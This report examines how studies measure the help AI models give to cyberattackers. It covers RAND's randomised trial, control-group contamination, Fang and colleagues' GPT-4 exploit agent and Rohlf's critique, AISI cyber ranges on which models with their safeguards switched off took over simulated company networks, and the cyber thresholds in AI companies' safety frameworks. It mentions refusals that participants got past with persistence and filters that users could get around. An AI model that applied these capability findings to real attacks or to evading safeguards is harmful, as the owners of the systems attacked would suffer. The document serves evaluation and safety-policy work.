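*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run. The 157 participants took part between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly gave half of them access to AI, and the other half worked without it. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

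The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They included three complete attack chains. RAND divided participants into novices and "technical" participants, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, according to Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

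| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in completion of the easiest attack chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge, relative to those who did so without AI | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

RAND says its estimates for completing whole chains were "generally" not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

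A gain of 18 points sounds large, but a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. If a share *p*₁ of the *n*₁ people with AI succeed, and a share *p*₀ of the *n*₀ people without it, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀)

RAND's summary gives neither the number of novices nor the two success rates behind the 18-point difference. If half the participants were novices, and 48% of about 39 with AI and 30% of about 39 without it succeeded, the margin of error would be about 21 points. The true effect could then be anything from slightly negative to almost 40 points. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because both estimates have sampling error. With groups of that size, the 13-point gap between their gains would have a margin of about 30 points. Novices may well gain more from AI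 than people with some skill, but this trial gives only weak evidence of it, and RAND calls the evidence "limited".

The speed figures cover only people who completed a challenge, and AI may change who those people are. Suppose that without AI, three novices in ten finish, taking four hours each. With AI, the same three finish in two hours each, and three weaker novices finish in six. The average time among finishers is four hours in both cases, even though AI helped all six people. RAND's speed figure of 2.2 could therefore be too low. Meta's statistical test avoided this problem by including people who had not yet completed a phase.

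Safeguards also hindered some participants. Among those with AI, half met refusals and about a fifth needed three or more follow-up messages. Meta had used a version of Llama 3 without moderation, whereas RAND measured something closer to what a customer could get from an AI company in 2025. That may be less than an attacker could get from a downloaded model with its safeguards removed.

### What RAND's control group had

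RAND's published summary says only that the control groups had no AI access, not whether they could search the web or which hacking tools they had. They probably had some tools, since attacking a network without any would be very difficult, but this is a guess.

The missing detail about the control group's tools matters because AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. A search engine, a scanner and a good tutorial also help mainly with getting started. If the control group had all of these, the AI gave novices something beyond them, but if it had only a bare computer, a free beginner's guide might have produced part of the same gain.

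Motivation also complicates the comparison between groups. In a drug trial, a dummy pill can keep patients from knowing which group they are in, but people always know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that results may partly reflect what participants expect AI to do for them. People with AI may keep trying because they expect it to help, while people without it may give up early. Real attackers have expectations too, so this is a genuine effect of AI access, but it might disappear if the control group had an equally encouraging human tutor.

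### When almost everyone fails

A task that almost nobody completes can't reveal much uplift, even if AI greatly improves people's chances. Suppose AI triples the chance of completing a hard attack chain, from 0.5% to 1.5%, and a trial has 78 people in each group. The expected number of successes is about 0.4 without AI and 1.2 with it. In about a fifth of such trials, nobody in either group would succeed.

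Statistical significance would require six successes with AI against none without it, which would happen in roughly one trial in a thousand. So the result would almost always be "no significant uplift", even if the AI tripled the success rate. The difference could still matter outside the laboratory, where 100,000 attempts would produce 1,500 break-ins instead of 500.

This is why we can learn little about whether AI helped from the near-universal failure on RAND's harder chains. The failure does show that the chatbots of 2025 didn't make those attacks easy for most participants. But this soon stopped being reassuring, because Sperisen and colleagues found that AI agents could complete the same challenges by April 2026.

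Researchers can get more information from hard tasks by scoring the intermediate steps, as Meta did with its four phases. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), few people in either group completed the laboratory work, but a larger share of those with AI reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Several experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also recommended this kind of scoring.

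Step scores can also exaggerate uplift, because early progress matters little if a later bottleneck still stops the attacker. A useful trial would report progress at each stage and include at least one complete task that a fair share of the control group can finish. RAND's easiest chain seems to have come closest to this.

### Search alone, a toolkit or an expert

The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees used many kinds of control. Some restricted the control group to basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others provided different software or access to human experts. One interviewee said that uplift is "always relative to something" and pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants.

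| Cyber trial | Without AI | With AI | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2023 | Google Search and other web resources | ChatGPT instead of search | One week for all the games |
| Meta, 2024 | Search engine and installed hacking tools | The same, plus Llama 3 | One hour in each condition |
| RAND, 2025–26 | No AI; the public summary gives no other details | Several leading chatbots | Eight hours |

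**Bare web search** is a suitable control for testing how much AI helps curious newcomers. Participants in this group can still use the search engine to find and download hacking tools. How far they get depends on the time limit. In an hour, a beginner may not find a suitable scanner, but in a month the same person could learn to use several. A short trial with a search-only control may therefore show a gain from AI that participants could also have made with more time. That gain is still real if lack of time stops most newcomers, but it is more a gain in speed than in ability.

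**A prepared toolkit**, like the one Meta provided, comes closer to showing what the model's advice adds for someone who already has the tools. But choosing and installing tools is part of what newcomers find difficult, and the researchers have done it for both groups, so the trial may understate how much AI helps real beginners. A toolkit also doesn't make a novice a skilled attacker. Meta's novices had one, plus a search engine, and still averaged about one phase in an hour without AI.

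**Help from a human expert** is a suitable baseline for modelling criminals who can ask a more experienced colleague. With this baseline, a small uplift is a reason for concern rather than reassurance. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time with search, 18% with a toolkit, 40% with an expert beside them and 35% with AI (all invented figures). The uplift from AI is 25 points over search, 17 over the toolkit and minus 5 over the expert. The negative figure is the most worrying because few would-be attackers have an expert on call, and this AI would give all of them something nearly as good.

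The ideal trial would include all these control groups, but each one requires more participants. Dividing 157 people into three control groups and one AI group leaves about 39 in each, which makes every comparison less precise. For most purposes, one well-equipped control group is probably better than three small ones. A trial about beginners could add a second control group with only a search engine. Comparing the two control groups would show how much the older tools help without AI.

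Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted standard sets of resources for common kinds of study, and wanted researchers to say which tool or way of working the AI would replace. Even without an agreed standard, readers need to know whether the control group had a search engine, which tools were installed, what instruction participants received and how long they worked. Each publication could report this in a few sentences without helping attackers.

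### Control groups that use AI anyway

A control group is only useful if it doesn't use the AI. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected more cheating than in drug trials, especially when the control group has internet access. Patients who don't receive an experimental drug usually can't get it elsewhere, but participants with internet access can easily open a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, adds that participants may use AI "after hours", when nobody is watching.

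Covert use, which researchers call contamination, makes uplift look smaller. If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses AI, gains as much from it as the AI group does and is otherwise typical, then

observed uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift

A true uplift of 20 points would appear as 19 if 5% of the control group used AI anyway, but as 12 if 40% did. In the biology trial, the researchers blocked AI on participants' laptops and on the network, and 4 of the 76 people in the control group (about 5%) still admitted to occasional use. Others may have used it without admitting it, but even a somewhat higher rate would reduce the measured uplift only slightly. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain a null result in a trial with good controls. It could be a much bigger problem in a trial where participants work at home and only promise not to use AI.

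People in the control group can also benefit from AI without using it, if someone in the AI group tells them what worked. Paskov and colleagues list remedies including separate schedules for the groups, restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study in which people can admit breaking the rules without penalty. The amnesty is useful because it gives researchers an estimate of *c* that they could use to correct the result.

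Blocking chatbots no longer removes AI from a control group, because search engines now include it. Someone who looks up an error message may get an AI-written answer above the ordinary links, and some of the linked pages are AI-written too. Exploit collections also contain AI-generated material, and VulnCheck found many such proofs of concept. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that this AI content makes a control less "clean" and suggests that researchers restrict certain search engines or websites. It also mentions that Anthropic has defined a control as having "2023 level online resources".

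Whether AI answers in search results contaminate the control group depends on what the trial is meant to measure. A company deciding whether to release one more chatbot could reasonably leave them in, because attackers will have them whatever the company does. Someone who wants to know what AI has added to the older tools has to take them out. Otherwise the control group also gets help from AI, and the trial measures only what the chatbot adds beyond that help.

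Limiting the control group to the web of 2023 removes most of the AI, but it also removes everything people have written since then without AI, including advisories and exploits for newer flaws. If the task involves a flaw from 2025, the control group would lack information that any attacker could find with a search engine, and researchers would credit the AI with supplying it. They can avoid this by choosing targets whose flaws were public before the cutoff, or by letting the control group use the current web with AI summaries and chatbots blocked. The second option would leave some AI-written pages, but these would probably distort the results less than losing several years of human work.

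The Atlantic Council's participants used Google when its results were still largely free of AI answers. A control group given "Google Search and other web resources" would be a stronger control today. If RAND's control groups had ordinary web search in late 2025, some of their members may have seen AI answers despite having no "AI access", and the measured uplift would then understate the effect of AI as a whole. Such changes in search also make it hard to compare trials from different years.

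### Teams that chose AI for themselves

Competitions attract far more people than trials do, but the entrants choose whether to use AI. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking challenges and sells security training, compares 120 teams that used AI agents with human oversight to 958 "human-only" teams in a three-day capture-the-flag contest in November 2025. All the teams attempted the same 36 challenges, and 87 of the AI teams (about 73%) and 441 of the others (46%) solved at least one.

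Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams. The same document gives solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of only 1.7. The lower ratio appears to leave out teams that solved nothing. Including them would raise it to about 2.7, because more of the human-only teams solved nothing. The rest of the difference is probably because Hack The Box calculates a ratio for each challenge and then averages the ratios, so a challenge that few teams solved can strongly affect the result. For example, if AI teams solve one challenge 50% of the time against 40% for human-only teams, and another 5% of the time against 1%, the ratios are 1.25 and 5, with a mean of about 3.1. Over both challenges together, the AI teams solved only 1.3 times as many.

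Hack The Box didn't assign teams to use AI, although it calls the contest a "controlled comparison". A team that can set up AI agents for a contest may be better at hacking, or more determined, than one that can't. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, supports this suspicion with data from a later contest. Only 54 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark had designated AI agent accounts, but agents appeared in 17 of the top 25. AI may have helped those teams reach the top, or strong teams may have been the first to adopt it. The company's methodology note for the 2025 contest also doesn't explain how it checked that human-only teams worked without AI. If some of them did use it, that could have pushed the ratio in the opposite direction.

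The results for the best teams should also be read with care. AI teams' advantage in solve rate shrank to 1.69 among the top 5%, and the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box presents this as a sign of a ceiling on what AI can do, but there were eight times as many human-only teams as AI teams. If AI made no difference and every team had the same chance of coming first, a human-only team would still win 89% of the time.

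Weaker teams' results seem to contradict RAND's hint that AI makes novices faster. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, which Hack The Box blamed on unproductive loops and poor oversight. Another possible explanation is that AI let some weak teams solve challenges they would otherwise have abandoned, as with the novice finishers, and those solutions took a long time. The contest also ranked teams by their results, which AI had already affected, so "comparable" teams may have had quite different skills from the start. Random assignment would have separated these explanations.

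Other recent studies of hacking challenges leave out parts of the comparison. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave its participants an AI assistant and ran autonomous agents on the same new challenges, so it compares agents with people who already have AI but doesn't measure what AI adds to people. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) looked at challenges with and without an AI agent framework. It relied mainly on one newcomer, so it can suggest how AI helps a beginner but not how much it helps beginners in general.

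## AI agents and older tools tested on the same targets

Researchers can have an AI agent attack a test system with little or no human help, then try an existing tool on the same system and compare the results. This is quicker than a trial with human participants, but the outcome depends heavily on which tool they pick and who operates it.

### GPT-4 against two scanners

In the best-known comparison of this kind, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (April 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 known flaws in open-source software, most of it for websites. They rebuilt the vulnerable systems in isolation and gave a GPT-4 agent a description of each flaw. The agent, written in only 91 lines of code, could browse and search the web, edit files and run commands.

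The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%). Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none. ZAP (a free website scanner) and Metasploit also exploited none.

The 87% is the share of flaws the agent exploited at least once in five tries. On a single try, it succeeded 40% of the time. Without the descriptions, it correctly identified five of the flaws but exploited only one (7%).

The scanners' score of zero is much less informative than it looks, because some of the flaws were in software that ZAP and Metasploit aren't designed to test, such as Python packages, and the researchers couldn't run the scanners on them. If there were five such flaws, for example, the scanners failed on ten, not 15. Fang and colleagues also wrote that the scanners can't exploit flaws autonomously and so are "strictly weaker" than the agent. That isn't quite right for Metasploit, which breaks into systems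 once a person has picked a target and an exploit.

The result of zero was therefore almost certain before the test began. If the test had instead used fifteen flaws with packaged exploits in Metasploit, a competent user could have exploited nearly all of them.

Later surveys dropped these caveats. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that GPT-4 outperformed conventional scanners, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87% and 0% figures. It also calls the scanners "commercial", although Fang and colleagues tested open-source ones.

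### Rohlf's objection

The security researcher Chris Rohlf thought the agent had probably copied its exploits. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The US government's vulnerability database linked to them, and its entry for a flaw was often the first result on Google. GPT-4 failed when Rohlf gave it only the description of one flaw, because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

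Rohlf's count suggests a much stronger rival than either scanner, namely a person who looks up each flaw and runs whatever exploit is there.

| Method | Flaws exploited, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| ZAP and Metasploit | 0 |
| GPT-4 agent without the descriptions, five tries | 1 |
| Person who runs the public exploits Rohlf found, if all of them work | 11 |
| GPT-4 agent with the descriptions, five tries | 13 |

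The agent's advantage is 87 percentage points over the scanners and 13 over this hypothetical person. Copying can't explain all 13 of the agent's successes, since at least two were on flaws for which Rohlf found no public exploit. But nobody outside the research group could check how it managed the other 11, because Fang and colleagues didn't release their code, their prompts or the model's outputs. The agent's poor result without the descriptions doesn't show whether it copied exploits or wrote them, because removing the description makes both harder.

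Rohlf wanted a test that gave GPT-4 the description but no web search. That would show whether GPT-4 could write exploits, but not what a real attacker could do with it, since real attackers can search the web.

The sample also had an unusually high share of flaws with public exploits. Rohlf found exploits for 73% of them, whereas Householder and colleagues found exploits for 4.2% of the flaws in their far larger study. The two counts used different sources, but the gap is probably so wide because Fang and colleagues kept only flaws they could reproduce, and a flaw with a public exploit is easier to reproduce.

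Public exploits weaken the paper's cost comparison too. An average run cost $3.52, or $8.80 per working exploit at a 40% success rate. The researchers assumed a human expert would need 30 minutes at $50 an hour, or $25, and concluded that the agent was 2.8 times cheaper. At that wage, $8.80 pays for just under 11 minutes. An expert who finds a few lines of working code on the first page of search results might well finish in that time.

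Fang and colleagues don't seem to have replied to Rohlf directly. Koshy (2024) shared the critique on a security mailing list in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, and added two days later that what matters is how fast attackers exploit a flaw compared with how fast owners patch it. This is a fair point in the agent's favour, because an agent that only copies exploits could still help an attacker a lot by trying them on many systems before the owners install a patch.

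*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a later paper from much the same research group (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues), tested teams of agents on 14 real flaws, this time without describing the flaws to them. The teams did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agents. Withholding the descriptions partly meets Rohlf's objection, but the 4.3 figure compares AI agents with other AI agents.

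Better evidence came in 2026 from *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, in which Heelan had two agents write exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. The flaw had no public exploit, so the agents had to work from the source code by trial and error. They solved most of the challenges in under an hour. Rohlf's doubt that AI could write exploits is therefore out of date, but the criticism of the 2024 experiment still applies.

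Rohlf also warned that we shouldn't "confuse things AI can do with things we can only do with AI". With ZAP and Metasploit, the user decides what to look up and what to try next. The GPT-4 agent made those decisions itself, so the natural comparison is with a person who has the same tools and search engine. Even AutoSploit, which selected targets and exploits automatically in 2018, would have been a closer match than a scanner that isn't built to break in.

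### RAND's retest

RAND could compare agents with people because it already had results from its human trial. After the trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets the company's models run commands on a computer. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only to get around frozen programs.

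Participants in the original trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges, even with 2025 chatbots. Fang and colleagues assumed an expert costs $50 an hour, and at that rate eight hours of one person's time costs $400.

This is strong evidence that the agents could do something most of the participants couldn't, but weaker evidence about what caused the change. The retest used newer models, let them run commands themselves and removed the participant, all at once. A participant who had to copy commands back and forth between a chatbot and a terminal might have done much better with an agent built on the same 2025 model.

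RAND concludes that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. That is likely, given how simple the prompts were, but it is an inference, because the retest included no novices. A novice might not notice that a program had frozen, for example. Professional intruders might have solved the harder challenges with older tools. So the retest is better evidence of what agents add for beginners than of what they add for experts.

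The researchers also saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved it time and money. They present this as a risk for organisations that clean up only partly after a break-in. It also skews comparisons, because an agent tested second on a partly compromised system will look faster and cheaper than it really is.

### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

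The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

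AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a simulation of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in. The goal was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research network.

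On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The run counts below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 that finished | None |
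| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All 12 runs succeeded. The sample is small, but if the runs were independent, the true success rate is at least about 78%, with 95% confidence.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so a member of the public using the same models might get refusals. Security software ran on the machines, but no human or AI was watching for intruders or responding to alerts. One built-in Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

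The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never got into the network. If the router mistake and the missing defenders had made the network easy to break into, it should have succeeded at least once. Its failure is good evidence that the newer models' own abilities made the difference, though it doesn't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would have done without the mistake.

The models also had older tools in every run. They started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many standard hacking tools, so the results reflect both the models and the tools. But GPT-5.6 Sol had no success on the same range, and AISI reported that the newer models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. A beginner with Kali Linux and a search engine would almost certainly have failed, though a team of professional intruders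 might have succeeded. AISI compared the models only with one another and didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker.

Other recent tests also compare new models with old ones. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any of the "Elite" challenges. These results show how fast the models are improving, but not whether a specialist with good tools would have solved more of the hard challenges than either model.

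### Human experts and purpose-built tools

AISI does compare models with human experts in another kind of test. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's "time horizons", which rate a model by how long the tasks it can complete take a human expert. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours completes 80% of the tasks that take an expert about three hours. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

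A time horizon compares an agent with a competent person, which a scanner's score can't do. But it depends on how many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) the agent may use. AISI's estimate allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many, so under AISI's limit it would usually have run out long before it finished.

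Some studies take their human figure from old records instead. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working exploits for eight of the flaws by itself. For comparison, Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit. But attackers may have spent most of that time on other targets, or may not have wanted the flaw until later, so the figure doesn't show how much work an exploit took. Measuring how much faster the model is would require timing human exploit writers on the same patches.

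In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), Happe and Cito tested an agent on a Windows company network and concluded that its cost compared well with that of human penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems. The agent's results varied from run to run. Their review, *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), describes an experiment in which agents could solve hacking challenges if similar ones were well documented in public. That finding resembles Rohlf's objection, because a person could have read the same documents.

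Purpose-built attack software is harder to beat than ZAP. In August 2025 the security company Horizon3.ai announced, in *Horizon3.ai’s NodeZero® Becomes First AI to Fully Solve Game of Active Directory*, that its automated testing product had fully compromised a public practice network in 14 minutes. It said this was 50 times faster than human experts, which implies they would need nearly 12 hours. The company sells the product, and its engineers could have practised on the network because it is public. Still, a general-purpose agent that took an hour on that network would look slow next to NodeZero, even if it looked impressive next to ZAP. Horizon3.ai calls NodeZero an AI, so it is a poor baseline for measuring what AI adds to older tools.

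AI agents that look for new flaws should be compared with automated bug-finding tools. A fuzzer runs a program on many altered inputs and watches for crashes. Static analysis checks code for mistakes without running it, and symbolic execution works out which inputs would lead a program to a particular point. In 2016, competitors in the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, built systems that found and exploited flaws with no human help. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites that contest as an early example of end-to-end automation. Systems have therefore been able to find and exploit flaws automatically for at least ten years, although not on a hardened company network.

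These tools usually need a skilled person to set them up. The 2026 blog post *In the last 3-4 months, AI models have made an immense jump* describes an AI pipeline that combines code review, symbolic execution, fuzzing and exploitation. According to the post, every step used to take significant manual analysis. Google's free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, needs a small program called a harness to connect the fuzzer to each piece of software. According to the review by Happe and Cito, Google began using AI to write harnesses in 2023 and had found 26 flaws with AI help by November 2024. Because the fuzzer did the searching, an engineer who wrote the same harnesses by hand would presumably have found many of the same flaws, only more slowly.

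### Equal terms for a tool-only group

A fair comparison needs a group of competent people who attack the same targets with older tools and no AI. They should be regular users of such tools who can choose which ones to bring and search the web for public exploits. Someone who only runs a scanner and reads the report would not qualify.

| Group to compare with an AI agent | What the comparison would show |
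|---|---|
| Older tools running automatically, with no operator | How much the agent gains by deciding what to do next |
| Beginners with older tools | What the agent adds for people with little skill |
| Experts with older tools | Whether the agent can replace an expert |
| The same agent without web search | How much the agent relies on published exploits |

Both sides also need the same starting access and the same setup, including any mistakes in it. If AISI repaired the router before inviting professional intruders to attack Zero Energy, the intruders would face a harder network than the models did. Every attempt should start from a fresh copy of the target, so that no attacker can build on an earlier attacker's work as one of RAND's agents did.

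Equal tooling also matters when researchers compare models with each other. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos completed the attack when the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live network. The testers then gave a weaker model a cheap attack harness, which is software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps, and the gap closed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that tests should measure the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but this result undercut its own ranking. If the harness supplies that much of the ability, a human expert should get to use its tools as well.

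An AI agent and a human expert can't be given both equal time and equal money if their hourly costs differ. GPT-6.2 Astra worked on Zero Energy for 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 per hour. At the $50 hourly rate used by Fang and colleagues, an expert would cost $770 for the same time, or could work for less than three and a half hours for the same money. Equal time is the better test of ability, but equal money is closer to what matters to a criminal who has to hire help. Researchers could avoid the choice by recording the time and money spent by each success, so that readers can compare results at any limit.

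Even between models, equal token counts don't mean equal budgets. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token range test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek.

The number of attempts can greatly change a result. The review by Happe and Cito describes how Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times to look for a flaw in part of the Linux kernel, and eight runs found it. At that rate, one attempt would find the flaw 8% of the time and ten independent attempts 57% of the time. Comparing ten attempts by an agent with a single scan by an older tool would therefore measure the effect of extra attempts along with skill. Both should get the same limit on time or money and make as many attempts as it allows.

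The scoring has to match as well. AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's successes as a share of the runs that finished. Normally, a person who gives up counts as a failure, so an agent's run that stops early should too, unless a fault in the test equipment stopped it.

RAND wants future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. AI agents and older tools would have to face the same defenders, and this could change the ranking. A scanner sends a lot of traffic that a defender might notice. An agent that tries hundreds of ideas overnight might also set off alarms that a patient expert would avoid, or it might finish before anyone reacted. We can't tell from the results above which is more likely.

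An expert group for Zero Energy, with twelve people working 15.4 hours each, would cost about $9,200 at $50 an hour, and perhaps several times that at the rates good professionals charge. Even the higher figure would be a modest addition to a range that took five months to build.

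## Comparison points in safety thresholds and risk estimates

Before a company can use test results like those from Zero Energy to decide whether to release a model, someone has to decide how much help to attackers is too much. AI companies set these limits in safety frameworks, public documents that define thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

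The wording of a framework can have legal consequences. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the EU, a company can show it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. A company that promises to act when a model gives attackers "material uplift" may therefore have to explain what it is comparing the model with.

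### What the frameworks compare with

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, collected the companies' cyber thresholds. The versions below date from 2025.

| Company | Key part of the cyber threshold | Comparison point |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" | Whatever the public can get |
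| OpenAI, "High" level | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | How hard attacks are at present |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | Can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | None |
| Anthropic | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks" | Not stated |
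| Meta | "for significantly less than cost of services on black market" | The price of hiring criminals |

Only Amazon's threshold names existing tools. Meta also uses human experts as a comparison point, in a threshold about flaws that would take an expert team a month or more to find. Anthropic's entry is out of date because the company's 2026 safety policy doesn't cover cyber risk, as Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*.

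OpenAI's framework also uses the tools available in 2021 as a baseline, including in its threshold for biological and chemical threats. Neither of its cyber thresholds mentions that date.

Government documents are no more specific. According to Halstead and Righetti, a 2025 draft of misuse guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for estimating the risk a model adds beyond existing technologies. That principle doesn't specify whether existing technologies include AI models already on the market. NIST's more general AI Risk Management Framework includes no comparison in its test for intolerable risk. Jackson and colleagues quote it as saying that a risk may be intolerable if, for example, "severe harms are actually occurring".

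A baseline doesn't help much if the threshold is vague about the size of the change from it. Jackson and colleagues criticize words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", which each company can interpret for itself. A few thresholds have used numbers. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs, and a 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework proposed one at more than doubling an operator's productivity. OpenAI later removed that figure for unknown reasons.

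### A model slightly better than the last one

The possible comparison points are the tools available at a fixed past date, today's tools without AI, and everything available now, including rival AI models. OpenAI's 2021 clause and the "2023 level online resources" that Anthropic has used to define a control group both use a fixed date. Meta's expert teams and criminal services are closest to today's tools without AI, though criminals for hire may use AI themselves. Amazon's wording could mean either of the last two comparison points, because a chatbot anyone can use is a publicly available tool.

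Jackson and colleagues say that most frameworks effectively use the last kind, comparing new models with the best existing ones. None of the cyber thresholds in the table mentions other AI models, so these comparisons must come from other parts of the frameworks or from how companies apply them.

The choice of comparison point matters most when a model is only slightly better than its predecessor. Suppose people using the best available AI model break into a test system 40% of the time, and people using a new model do so 43% of the time.

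| Baseline (all figures invented) | Success rate at baseline | Success rate with the new model | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | 43% | 33 |
| Today's tools without AI | 14% | 43% | 29 |
| Best AI model now available | 40% | 43% | 3 |

If the company treats 15 points as material, the new model crosses the threshold under the first two baselines but not under the last. The older model also crossed it under the first two, with 30 and 26 points, so a company using either baseline should already have safeguards on that model and would carry them over to the new one. A company that compares only with the best available model could release the new one without adding safeguards.

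The 3-point figure also assumes that attackers can use the older model. If its developer blocks hacking requests or offers it only to selected partners, attackers' best alternative may be a weaker, downloadable model. If that model gave them a 25% success rate, the new model's uplift would be 18 points, enough to cross the threshold.

Amazon's tests illustrate the gap between how a threshold is worded and how it is applied. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes automated cyber tests that compared the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nova Premier answered more security questions correctly but did no better on 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. Amazon's security teams also tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that evades detection and to find unknown flaws. Amazon judged the model safe to release.

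The baseline in Amazon's threshold is what a moderately skilled person could do with public research and tools, which the comparison with Nova Pro doesn't measure. On at least one challenge, content filters stopped Nova Premier before it produced a working exploit, so the result partly reflects Amazon's safeguards and may understate what the model could do for someone who got around them.

### The boiling frog

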